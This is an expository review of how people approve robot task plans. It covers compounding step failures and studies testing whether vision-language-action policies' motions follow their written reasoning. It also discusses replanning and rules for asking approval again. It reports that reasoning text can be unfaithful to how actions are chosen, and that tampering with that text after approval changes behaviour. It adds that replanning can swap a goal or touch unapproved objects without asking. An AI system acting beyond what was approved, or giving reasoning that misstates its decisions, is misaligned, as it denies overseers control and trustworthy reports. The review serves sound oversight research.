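If each of the eight low-level steps for moving a cup in *SHRIMP* works 95% of the time, the whole sequence works only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). For the sequence to work 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.4% of the time. A person who sees only the line "move the cup to the table" can easily overestimate the robot's chances because the eight steps behind it aren't visible.

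Real steps are not independent, and the true figure can be lower. Eze and Crick list published results for HULC, a learned policy, on chains of five simulated tasks. It completed the first task 88.9% of the time. If it had completed each later task at the same rate, it would have finished all five in 56% of the chains, but it did so in only 38%. One likely reason is that a step can succeed and still make the next one harder, for example by gripping a mug at an angle that makes it hard to put down.

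Retrying helps a great deal when a failure does no harm. If the robot detects every failed step and can retry it once with the same 95% chance of success, all eight steps succeed about 98% of the time. TiPToP can't detect and retry failed steps because it takes no more images after the first ones, which Shen and colleagues consider its most important limitation.

A failed step may also leave the scene changed. An arm that stalls while reaching for the mug, for example, may already have pushed it towards the edge of the counter. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, *CodeActionBench* counted 444 unfinished actions out of 2,450 (18.1%) on simulated robots. Some unfinished actions never began because the motion planner rejected them, but across all the setups tested, simulated time advanced during 69% of them, so the robot could have moved things before it stopped.

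### Finishing a step and doing it acceptably

All these success rates measure whether the robot completed its task. The person who approved the plan also cares whether the robot did it in a way they would have allowed.

| | The approver would have allowed the motion | The approver would have refused it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finishes the step | It lifts the mug and keeps it clear of the child | It lifts the mug over the child's arm without spilling |
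| The robot doesn't finish | It misses the handle and stops | It drops the mug on the child's arm |

A success rate counts everything in the top row as a success, including the mug that passes over the child. It also gives a harmless miss and a scald the same weight. HAMMR's 89% and Verify2Act's 83.3% therefore don't measure how often the robot would do something the approver would have refused.

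Some newer benchmarks score safety separately from success. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated object, and the robot itself, a health score that drops with excessive force, heat or contact with liquid. Its tasks allow both careful solutions and destructive shortcuts, so a robot can reach the goal and still score badly on safety. But the health scores fall only when damage occurs, so carrying tea over a laptop without spilling it doesn't lower them, even though most owners would object.

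The clearest figures come from VLAs, learned policies that don't divide the work into separate modules, so the figures may not apply to robots like HAMMR or TiPToP. Peng and colleagues found that 6% to 21% of successful runs by VLAs trained on their tasks broke a safety rule, for instance by spilling something or knocking it over. Two of the policies each succeeded in about 32% of runs, but one broke the rules in 24% of all its runs and the other in 18%.

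*SafeManip* (2026) suggests that unreliable skills and unacceptable behaviour are related. When a safety rule applied, learned policies broke it roughly 1.7 to 7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. More reliable skills should therefore reduce unacceptable behaviour, but successful runs also included violations.

For robots built from separate skills, the best evidence comes from the experiments by Lee and colleagues and Brunke and colleagues in which robots carried water over laptops. These experiments show that a motion can pass every collision check and still be one that people would refuse, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. None of these studies asked the person who approved a step to judge the motion that followed. Researchers could fairly cheaply have people approve written steps, compute the trajectories in simulation, and then ask the same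 people which trajectories they would have stopped.

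## From approved text to motions in learned policies

In a robot built from separate skills, an approved step at least determines which skill runs. A vision-language-action (VLA) model computes motions from the camera images, the instruction and any plan together, without selecting a skill, so the motions may match the approved plan even if the plan had no effect on them.

Whether that matters depends on what the person did when asked to approve the plan. If they accepted the tea plan as written, they mainly need plan fidelity, meaning the robot's motions and their results match the plan. If they first changed "white mug" to "blue mug", they also need that change to alter where the gripper goes.

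### The plan as one input among several

Some VLAs write reasoning text before they move, such as a description of the scene, a list of steps and the next thing to do. Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025), in *OneTwoVLA*, give a formula for how such a policy then chooses its motions:

A ~ π(· | I, I_ref, ℓ, R, s)

Here A is a short run of motor commands and π is the policy. Its inputs are the current camera images (I), the images from the last time it wrote text (I_ref), the person's instruction (ℓ), the latest reasoning text (R) and the robot's physical state (s). An approved plan would enter as R. The formula does not require the policy to give R more weight than the images, or any weight.

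How much the text affects a learned policy's motions depends on training. Developers usually train these policies on demonstrations, adjusting the network until its motions resemble the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator picks up the mug whenever a demonstration starts with a mug on an empty counter, the network can predict the motion from the images alone and score just as well without using the text. The text also adds little information during a task, because the policy writes it from the same images and instruction that it uses to choose its motions.

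Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, make the same point about robots in which one network plans and another moves the arm. Ordinary training does not force the second network to rely on the plan, especially if each training scene has only one possible target.

### Measuring a plan's influence on the motions

To find out how much the plan affected the robot's motions, Xie and colleagues adapted π0.5, an existing VLA, into a two-part system. A planner writes up to seven waypoints at a time. Each waypoint gives a target position for the arm, an open or closed gripper, and a number of control steps. An "action expert" then turns each waypoint into motor commands. Few people could approve such a plan, because it consists of numbers, but this format let the researchers change one detail and hold everything else fixed.

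The action expert starts from random noise and refines it into a motion, so it produces slightly different motions even from identical inputs. Xie and colleagues use this natural variation as a yardstick for their first measure, sensitivity:

S = (median change in the actions when the plan changes) ÷ (median change in the actions when only the noise changes)

At a sensitivity of 100%, changing the plan alters the motion as much as running the same plan again with fresh noise. The second measure, utility, concerns the outcome:

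U = (success rate with the plan intact) − (success rate with the plan's targets erased)

The researchers erase a target by replacing it with the arm's position at the start of that segment, so the plan is in effect for the arm to stay where it is. They ran both tests on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks.

| Design | Sensitivity to the target | Success with the plan intact | Utility |
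|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: the target is one more input | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Target fed into every layer of the action expert | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| The researchers' fix | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

In the standard design, the robot did just as well with its targets erased. Swapping the main camera image changed the action expert's actions by 281% of the noise yardstick, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%. The action expert had learned to work out where to go from the image and instruction, so the plan's target was redundant.

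The second row shows why high sensitivity is not enough. When the researchers fed the target into every layer, the arm followed the target but made too little use of the camera to correct itself, and it failed most tasks by running out of time. A household robot built this way might reach for where the plan placed the mug, even if someone had since moved it. The fix, normalized goal modulation, feeds the target into every layer only while the action expert works out the rough shape of the motion. During training, the researchers also blurred the target and sometimes left it out, so the network still had to use the images. The plan then made a measurable difference, although the robot still completed 88.8% of the tasks with the targets erased.

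A robot may still follow its plan when the utility is zero, because the plan and the motions come from the same images and instruction and can agree without either depending on the other. Someone who accepts the plan unchanged may therefore get what they approved, but someone who moves the mug's target from the edge of the table to the middle may see the corrected number on the screen while the arm still heads for the edge.

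Neither measure shows whether an edit moves the arm in the right direction, because sensitivity measures only the size of the change and utility only what happens when the targets disappear. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, on one underlying VLA. In trials on a real two-armed robot, the standard design succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts and the fixed one in 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

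### Correct text and the wrong motion

A policy can also write the correct step and then carry out a different one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a VLA to write its full plan, the steps it had finished, and the next step. On the simulated tasks used in training, the text was always correct, and most failures came from the motions. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, which an approver would have had no reason to reject, but the gripper took the cream cheese.

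Their remedy, called SEAL, checks motions against the text before the robot moves:

1. The policy writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate motion sequences for that step. They differ because the policy has a random element.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
4. A separate vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the text and answers yes or no.
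5. The robot runs the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded on 94% to 97% of the familiar tasks, depending on the training data. It helped most when conditions differed from training. With a new camera angle and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, over 17% ahead of the next-best method. It also did up to 15% better than earlier methods on new combinations of familiar steps.

This comes close to what an approval gate needs, because it would make the motions follow the text that the person accepted. But GPT-4o receives only the image from the start of the task and the predicted image from the end of the step. A motion that lifts the mug over a child's arm would pass if it ended with the mug safely in the gripper. Wu and colleagues also report that the vision-language model can be wrong about fine contact between the gripper and an object, and that SEAL cannot choose a good motion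 if all ten candidates are bad.

All of the tests ran in simulation, where the software could predict each outcome by running a copy of the same simulated world. A kitchen robot would need a learned model of the kitchen or a detailed digital replica, and any errors in either would carry over into its predictions.

Training can partly align a policy's motions with its text in advance. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, note that existing vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn the link between text and action implicitly from demonstrations. Their method, CoRAct, rewards the policy when its motion matches the movement described in the text and when the predicted result matches the position the text gives. With these rewards, the gripper's state agreed with the text 91.8% of the time, up from 69.8%, and the average position error fell from about 4 millimetres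 to under 2.

The same training made corrections to the text more effective. In a simulated flower-insertion task, the rewards raised the success rate from 52% to 66% when another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected the policy's faulty text during the task. Without corrections, the rewards raised the rate only from 24% to 26%, presumably because matching the text more closely helps little when the text is wrong.

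Zhang and colleagues also ran real-robot trials, in which CoRAct outperformed three other VLAs on all three tasks. Those trials measured success, so they don't show how closely the real arm followed its text. This text is far more detailed than a household plan, specifying movements, rotations and gripper states for the next few actions. Zhang and colleagues leave subgoals and longer plans, which a person could approve more easily, to future work.

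### What happens when someone edits the text

The most direct test of whether a person's correction would work is to edit the text and change nothing else. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short text, performs ten small actions, and then writes a new text. The test used ten simulated tasks, all set in the same scene, so the images cannot show which task the person wants.

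Software made a text wrong by replacing each object name with another. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers applied this swap to the instruction, the reasoning text, or both, and ran 600 attempts for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written by the policy from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
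| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Success fell by 85.8 points when the instruction was wrong. Supplying the correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 of those points and improved success on all ten tasks, so the text clearly affected what the robot did. But the remaining gap was 38.0 points, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted 5 to 15 before the experiment.

Some of the gap may come from the conflict between the two texts, or from the way the researchers inserted the correct one, which differed slightly from how the policy normally receives its own text. Even so, correcting only the reasoning text can't be relied on to make the robot behave as it would have if the instruction had been right.

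In the second row, the instruction was correct and a person might well have approved it, yet wrong names in the reasoning text lowered performance by 20.8 points. Trinh and colleagues point out that common safeguards, including human approval of the instruction, do not check the reasoning text. Anyone who can tamper with that text after approval can change what the robot does.

An earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, which Trinh and colleagues cite, is closer to ordinary human correction. People gave feedback on a policy's reasoning text, and the researchers rewrote the text accordingly, once per attempt. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80%. The instruction was correct, so the edited text did not conflict with it.

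In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the text can also have almost no effect. Their system, TRUST, uses a second model to estimate, word by word, how likely a policy's reasoning text is to turn out correct. When the estimate falls too low, TRUST shifts the policy towards better words. They tested it in simulation on DeepThinkVLA and on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy.

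TRUST improved the text in both cases. An AI judge rated 90.0% of the driving policy's texts correct, up from 75.9%. Among 300 difficult driving clips, the number with collisions fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). The policy also wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total slowing after those statements nearly tripled. Across all 888 clips, however, the drop in collisions was small and not statistically significant.

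With corrections, DeepThinkVLA's claims about whether the robot was holding something went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and its claims about what to do next went from 68.8% to 85.9%. Its success rate fell slightly, from 78.86% to 78.26%, because the corrections turned 68 failures into successes but also 77 successes into failures.

Karnik and colleagues then compared DeepThinkVLA's uncorrected text with its gripper's movements. When the text called for grasping or releasing something, the gripper opened or closed as described 9.0% of the time, did the opposite 14.9% of the time, and hardly moved the rest of the time. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, since an arm still on its way to the mug doesn't need to close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are harder to justify. When the text called for a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

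In a smaller test of 100 attempts, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences are too small to rank the four conditions, but they make a large benefit from correct text unlikely.

### Why the results differ

Trinh et al. and Karnik et al. tested the same manipulation model and reached nearly opposite results, most likely because they changed different information. Trinh et al. changed the names of objects in tasks where only language identified the goal. Karnik et al. left the instruction correct throughout and mainly corrected claims about the robot's grip and next action, which the policy could often infer from its cameras.

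The effect of the text also depends on the task. Trinh and colleagues had earlier tested wrong object names on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. Performance fell by 19.3 points in the group where language alone set the goal, and by between 3.2 and 6.2 points in the other three. Karnik and colleagues pooled tasks from all four groups, which would have diluted any effect of the text.

That doesn't resolve the whole disagreement. The average loss across Trinh and colleagues' four groups is about 8 points. When Karnik and colleagues changed object names in their 100-attempt test, success rose by one point, and their margin of error rules out a loss of more than about five. The type of edit may account for the rest. Most of Trinh and colleagues' replacement names were for objects that weren't in the scene, which could disrupt the policy more than naming another object on the table.

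Models also differ in how closely their actions follow their reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another policy, GraspVLA, in which researchers paired each reasoning text with an instruction for a different task. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning text 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. An approver's edit to the reasoning text would therefore strongly affect GraspVLA's actions, but its effect on DeepThinkVLA's is uncertain, though both models display readable text.

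The driving results conflict as well. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text of four driving policies, including Alpamayo 1.5. They compared the effect of changing the text's meaning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", with the effect of paraphrasing it. Changing the meaning altered the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that texts calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths, as long as the policy had either its cameras or a record of the car's recent motion.

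These findings are compatible with fewer collisions under TRUST. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, so a change that looks small beside it could still slow a car enough to avoid a crash. Small changes also add up in a running simulation, because each one affects the camera images that follow. TRUST chooses among words that the policy was already likely to produce, so its corrections tend to fit the scene. When a text contradicts the images, for example by calling for hard acceleration towards a red light, the policy usually follows the images.

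The table compares the tests by what the text or plan added to the policy's other inputs.

| Test | What the text or plan added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, standard design | Targets that the images and instruction already implied | No loss when erased |
| Trinh and colleagues, wrong instruction | The only correct name for the goal | Success rose by 47.8 points |
| Karnik and colleagues, manipulation | Claims about the grip and next action, often visible to the cameras | No significant change |
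| Karnik and colleagues, driving | A better reading of difficult traffic scenes | Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on hard clips |
| Manalu and colleagues | A decision at odds with the scene | Small compared with blanking the cameras |

The pattern suggests that text has the most influence when it gives the policy information it can't get elsewhere. In the tea example, "the blue mug" is likely to affect the robot's motion when two mugs stand side by side and the instruction mentions only tea. "Keep the mug upright" may have less effect, because the policy has already learned from its demonstrations how to carry a mug. If those demonstrations used empty mugs, the approved words may not be enough to prevent a spill. No experiment in the table measured this on a physical robot.

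### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that reflects the decision

Better performance with reasoning text does not prove that the text explains the robot's behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the policy's performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. Reasoning would be functional but not faithful if, for instance, learning to write about a scene taught a network to recognise objects better, but the sentences it wrote had no effect on the motion that followed.

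In their example, a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If the stated reason is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. In the kitchen, the robot might write that it will carry the mug around the left side of the table because a child is sitting on the right. The approver agrees and sees the robot go left. But if the robot goes left only because its demonstrators always did, it will also go left when the child sits on the left.

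Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo driving policy, one with extra reinforcement learning, to see whether better driving came with better reasoning. An annotator judged the reasoning texts from both versions for 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the planned path even where the text stayed the same or got worse, so text quality was a poor guide to driving quality.

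They then trained a model called Pinocchio to check for contradictions between the scene, the policy's description of it, the reason for the manoeuvre, the chosen manoeuvre and the planned path. Using Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward made the policy more consistent. On held-out driving data from Germany, 61.4% of its outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate paths. The policy trained with Pinocchio had a path error about 4% higher.

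A policy can pass every check and still give reasoning that isn't faithful. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that it could choose its path in some other way and write an explanation consistent with that path. They also inserted hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into images of 66 scenes to see whether the policy would revise both its reasoning and its path. Their policy did so appropriately in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. These rates are very low for text that is supposed to explain what a vehicle will do, although the artificial images were unlike anything in training and the policies never had to drive the planned paths.

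Consistency may be enough for someone approving a single trip with the mug, since they want the robot to go left today. Faithfulness matters more when they rely on the stated reason to predict what the robot will do after the child moves.

### How much of the text a person could approve

A policy that kept changing its text would be hard to supervise even if its motions always matched that text. At LIBERO's 20 steps per second, each text from DeepThinkVLA covers half a second of movement, so a 15-second task can involve 30 texts. The real robot in Xie and colleagues' experiments requested a new set of waypoints after each segment, typically about every half second.

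Nobody can approve all of these texts in advance, because each one depends on images that the camera has not yet taken. A person could approve the first text, but in DeepThinkVLA that approval would cover only the first ten steps. If the policy kept using the first text, the text would soon be false, because it describes the opening scene.

OneTwoVLA suits an approval gate better because it writes text only at certain moments, such as when it finishes a subtask, detects an error or requires a person's answer. Between those moments, it acts on the latest text. The first text contains a numbered plan for the whole task. For a four-step cocktail, the approver would have perhaps five texts to read, and the robot already pauses two or three seconds to write each one.

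Lin and colleagues tested OneTwoVLA on real robots that cooked tomato and egg, prepared hotpot and mixed cocktails. It succeeded in 87% of trials on average, 30 percentage points more than a similar policy that wrote no text. It also handled all 20 interruptions and requests from people, including a request for lemon vodka after the robot had started on orange vodka.

These results show the design works, but they don't show that the reasoning text caused the robot to change its actions. OneTwoVLA adds whatever the person says to the instruction, so the request for lemon vodka reached the policy through both the instruction and the new reasoning text. To separate their effects, researchers would have to change one and hold the other fixed, as Trinh and colleagues did.

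Some commercial designs give a person even less to approve. In Figure's Helix 02, the layer that moves the robot never receives a sentence that a person could correct. With Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, the arm would already be moving when a person read the next step.

To make an approval last, a designer could put the approved details in both the reasoning text and the instruction, which the policy receives at every step. After the person picks the blue mug and the kitchen table, "bring me a hot drink" would become "bring the blue mug to the kitchen table". In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, a wrong instruction hurt the robot's performance more than wrong reasoning text did, and the robot did best by far when both were right. Nobody has yet tested whether this method makes approvals last, and it would only help with details that a short instruction can express. The policy would still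 determine, for example, how high the mug is when it passes the child.

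## Replanning during the task and what the first approval covers

Even if the robot's motions closely follow the approved text, the plan may change before the task ends. The gripper can miss the mug, someone can move it, or the person can ask for something else. Software then often changes the remaining steps or their details, which roboticists call replanning. Unless the system requests approval again, the robot may finish the task using steps that nobody approved.

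### How the software changes a plan

In SayCan, the language model receives no feedback on whether a skill worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by turning feedback into text. After each skill, one piece of software reports whether it succeeded and another source lists the objects in view. The system adds these reports to the language model's prompt, and the model then writes the next step. If "pick up the mug" fails and the mug is still listed, the model will probably write the same step again. If the mug is no longer listed, the model may write a step to look for another one. The model can also generate a question for a person and use the answer.

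In 120 runs on SayCan's kitchen robot, success reports raised the completion rate from 30.8% to 48.7%, and adding object lists raised it to 60.4%. In some of these runs, people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan alone hardly ever recovered, while the version with both kinds of feedback completed between a third and three-quarters of those tasks, depending on the type. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because a person supplied the object lists.

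A second experiment comes closer to measuring how much worse a robot does when it sticks to its first plan. Huang and colleagues had a real arm stack blocks and sort food from condiments, with noise added to its movements so that it sometimes missed. The arm succeeded 20% of the time when the objects were listed only once, at the start, and 90% of the time with updated lists and success reports. The samples were small, and the version with a single list often failed because some objects were hidden when the list was made. But someone approving a plan at the start would have had the same incomplete list.

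Feedback also introduces new errors. If the success detector misses a success, the robot repeats a step it has already completed. If it reports a success that didn't happen, the robot may carry an empty gripper to the table. The language model sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed steps with objects that weren't there.

Some failures need an extra step before a retry can work. The system in *CAPE*, by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, checks each action's preconditions, the facts that must be true before the robot can carry it out. When one is false, software reports to the language model which action failed and, in the most detailed version, why. The model then proposes a corrective step. In one example, the plan for tidying a pantry includes putting the cereal away, but the robot isn't holding it. The model inserts "grab cereal" and continues.

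In another example, a one-armed Boston Dynamics Spot robot is collecting things for a run. It has to pick up an energy drink but is already holding a cap, so the model proposes putting the cap on the door. The robot isn't near the door, so the model adds a step to walk there. Both steps are sensible, but someone who approved "pick up energy drink" didn't approve where the cap would go.

Raman and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated household tasks and had people judge whether the resulting plans would accomplish the task. The share of correct plans rose from 28.89% with SayCan to 49.63%. Nearly all of CAPE's plans could run from start to finish, so about half would have run without accomplishing the task. The share of correct plans should be higher with today's language models, which are much newer. The gap between plans that run and plans that are correct still matters for approval, because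 a failed precondition stops the robot and gives a person a chance to look at the plan. Automatic repair removes that stop, even when the repaired plan is wrong.

Some newer systems, such as ADM-Planner and Gemini Robotics ER 2, replan all the time, either after every skill or while the arm is still moving. In HMCF, the 2025 multi-robot framework, a robot reports problems such as a low battery or unsuitable ground to a central language model. That model collects every robot's location, battery level and progress, then reassigns the work. The robots carry on once their own models have checked the new tasks.

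Li and colleagues don't require a person to approve the new assignments. To reduce errors caused by long inputs, the central model works from a summary of which robot has which task instead of the full conversation. If a person says at the start to keep robots out of the baby's room, the summary might not include that instruction.

The third cause of replanning is a new instruction. *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot that accepts instructions partway through a task. In one exchange, the robot has picked up an egg and taken it to the counter when the user tells it to take the egg to the pot instead. The language model writes a plan that starts by picking up the egg, which the robot is already holding. The system shows the user each new plan before running it, and here the user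 deletes the extra step.

Four of the researchers used the system to collect 484 instructions, and they corrected 20% of the plans it showed them. In a later test on the same instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced exactly the right plan 67% of the time and the open model Qwen3 59% of the time. Both models did worse on instructions given during a task. The scoring was strict, since picking up the wrong one of two identical potatoes counted as an error, though the same mistake could matter with mugs. The steps a model derives from an instruction are often wrong, and a person who says "take it to the sofa" has approved only the destination, not those steps.

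### How often the approved plan survives

The chance of a plan change compounds over steps, as the chance of a step failure does. If each step has a 10% chance of forcing a change, a 12-step task finishes on the approved plan in 28% of runs (0.9¹²). The table repeats this calculation for other cases, and its last column uses the 61 actions of Figure's dishwasher run.

| Chance that a step forces a change | 4 steps | 12 steps | 61 steps |
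|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 78% | 29% |
| 5% | 81% | 54% | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 28% | 0.2% |

The 10% chance that a step changes the plan is an assumption, but it is plausible because about 18% of Claude Opus 5's actions in *CodeActionBench* did not finish. At 10%, a 12-step task has 1.2 changes on average. For anything longer than a simple fetching task, an approval that covers only the exact plan will usually lapse before the robot finishes.

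Many of these changes are trivial, however. If half of them are retries that the person doesn't mind, the chance of a change that matters drops to 5% per step, and 54% of 12-step runs finish without one. How often the robot has to ask therefore depends heavily on which changes require approval.

### Five kinds of change

The person at the kitchen table approved the plan because it named the right drink and destination, and none of its steps looked harmful. This section's table sorts changes by how far they depart from that plan.

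| Change | In the kitchen | Which of the approver's reasons still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The gripper misses the handle and tries again | All of them, if the first attempt moved nothing |
| New parameter | A book is in the way, so the robot puts the mug down 20 centimetres to the left | The drink and the table, but perhaps not the spot |
| Inserted or reordered step | The robot moves the fruit bowl to reach the mug | Those for the original steps, but the person never considered the bowl |
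| New object or tool | The mug has gone, so the robot takes another one | The destination, but perhaps not the drink |
| Changed goal | There is no tea left, so the robot brings a glass of water | None, apart from the person being thirsty |

A retry is the easiest form of replanning to accept, because it repeats an action the person already approved. But repetition adds risk, even if the first attempt moved nothing. Someone who would accept two attempts at gripping a full mug might not accept ten, so even retries need a limit.

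When replanning changes a parameter, whether the first approval still applies depends on the size and direction of the change. It would cover putting the mug 20 centimetres closer to the middle of the table, but not five centimetres closer to the toddler. Both placements fit the words "put it down", so a system that compares only the text of the old and new plans would miss the difference.

An inserted step is different because the approver's reasons for accepting the plan don't cover it. They considered the mug and the table, but not the fruit bowl. Some inserted steps are harmless, such as driving half a metre closer to the counter, but the first approval gives no grounds for a step that touches an object the plan didn't mention. Reordering steps can matter just as much. If a robot fetches the tea before clearing a space on the table, it has to clear the table while holding a hot drink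 or put the mug down somewhere else.

A new object can invalidate the approval even if the list of steps stays the same. For example, a second mug on the counter may hold yesterday's tea or belong to someone else. A new tool can be worse. A tray might let the robot carry the tea without gripping the mug, but the mug could slide off.

A robot can change the goal of a task in a way that looks helpful. In one of Huang and colleagues' demonstrations, a robot failed to lift a purple block and was told that the block was too heavy, so the language model proposed finding a lighter one. The instruction was to put any two blocks in a bowl, so a different block still met the goal. If the person had wanted that particular block, the same reasoning would have replaced their goal with an easier one. Similarly, a robot that can't find tea might bring water instead.

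The approver's reasons clearly stop applying when the robot handles something the plan didn't name or pursues a different result. They can also stop applying after a smaller change, such as a badly placed retry or a slight shift in position. The kind of change is a useful first check, but a good rule also has to consider what the change would bring the robot close to.

### When the plan stays the same and the kitchen changes

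An approval can also become outdated even if the robot never replans. Suppose a toddler climbs onto the chair next to the placemat after the person has approved the plan. The mug is still on the counter, every skill works, and the robot puts the tea down exactly where the plan says. No step has failed, so nothing prompts the software to replan or ask.

The checks described above wouldn't help. CAPE's preconditions cover what the robot needs in order to act, such as a free hand or being near the door. A child in the next chair doesn't prevent the robot from putting down a mug. Success reports would also be positive, because the mug would be on the table.

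A designer could store the conditions the approval depended on with the plan. For the tea, these might be that the chosen mug and the placemat haven't moved, and that no child is within a metre of the route or the placemat. Software would recheck these conditions before each step and ask for approval again if one had changed. Huang and colleagues' system for the tabletop robot already kept a list of objects it had seen earlier but could no longer see, and a similar comparison could show what had appeared since the approval.

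Deciding what to store is difficult because people rarely know all the assumptions behind their approval. For example, someone approving a trip with a mug wouldn't think to add "as long as the dog stays asleep". A short default list covering people, pets, hot surfaces and the named objects would catch many cases, but it can't be complete. A time limit would catch some of the rest. If the robot hasn't started a step within, say, ten minutes of the approval, it could show the plan again with a current picture of the scene. This also helps with changes that cameras can't detect, such as tea going cold.

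### Rules for asking again

Designers can choose between several rules for handling plan changes. The main ones differ in when the person has to think about the change and in what the robot does if the person isn't paying attention.

| Rule | What the person does | If the person is distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Reads and approves each changed plan | The robot waits |
| Approve branches in advance | Approves the recovery steps along with the plan | The robot follows an approved branch, or waits if none fits |
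| Approve a goal with bounds | Approves a result and limits on how to reach it | The robot changes anything within the limits |
| Notify, with a chance to veto | Objects within a set time | The robot goes ahead |
| Ask only when uncertain | Answers questions when the software can't settle on one option | The robot waits, but only if it has recognised that it is uncertain |

Asking every time is the simplest rule to understand. Stoyanchev and colleagues' system works this way for new instructions, and its users corrected 20% of the plans, so asking can be worthwhile. But those users were researchers collecting corrections, so they were more attentive than a tired parent would be. For a robot that retries often, the rule would produce many prompts with nothing to decide, and people become less attentive as the number of prompts grows.

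If people approve branches in advance, they do the reading at the start, when the robot can wait safely. A behaviour tree is one way to write the branches down. The plan would be longer, because three foreseeable problems for each of 12 steps would add 36 recovery lines. If the branches covered four out of five changes, the chance of another question at each step would fall from 10% to 2%, and 78% of 12-step runs would finish without one. But people would be approving recoveries from problems that hadn't happened, and they might skim those lines.

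A goal with bounds is shorter to read and covers changes that nobody foresaw. For example, a person might approve a robot bringing a mug of tea to the table within ten minutes, provided it touches nothing else except the cupboard door and stays at least a metre from the child. The robot could then retry, change its route or adjust its grip without asking. Writing such bounds is easier than making the robot obey them, which requires separate mechanisms.

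Cummings, How and colleagues describe a clear working example from military research in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. One operator supervises several unmanned vehicles that search for targets and track them. The operator approves a list of tasks, and the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves, choose their own routes and schedule their own refuelling. They may swap tasks later if this doesn't make the overall plan worse. Every weapon launch still needs the operator's approval, even when it fits the plan. Before the mission, the operator also decides whether each vehicle should use spare time to wait near its last task or search for new targets, so this small branch of the plan is approved in advance.

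In an experiment with this system, human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but it didn't significantly improve tasks that needed fast, exact calculation. These results suggest reasonable bounds. People should decide which tasks matter and approve irreversible acts, and the vehicles can work out routes. In the kitchen, the equivalent of a weapon launch might be turning on the stove or handing someone a hot mug.

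Notification with a veto corresponds to level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it suits changes that are easy to undo. If the robot announces that it is taking a longer route around the table, no reply is needed. Only announcing a switch to another mug is harder to justify, because someone who has gone to answer the door will miss the message and may drink old tea left in that mug. A short veto period gives little protection to anyone who isn't already watching the robot, and a long one delays the task almost as much as a question would.

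### Asking only when uncertain

The last rule has the best-developed theory. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person which step to take next. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

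The designer first calibrates the system on past cases:

1. They collect a set of situations, 400 in the main experiments, each with an instruction and a description of the scene.
2. For each situation, the language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. Software adds E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and software records the probability that it gives each letter.
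4. A person marks the correct option. The score for that case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model was far from choosing it.
5. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε, and software finds the score q̂ that roughly a share 1 − ε of the cases do not exceed.

During a task, the robot's software generates and scores options for the new situation in the same way. It keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person the remaining options and asks them to choose.

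Suppose calibration gives a q̂ of 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to pass. The approved mug is gone, and two others are on the counter. Suppose also that the model gives 0.55 to the white mug, 0.30 to the blue one, and less than 0.1 to each other option. Both mugs pass, so the robot asks which one to take. If the white mug had scored 0.85 and the blue one 0.08, the robot would have taken the white mug without asking.

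The guarantee is that the kept set includes the correct option with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

P(correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

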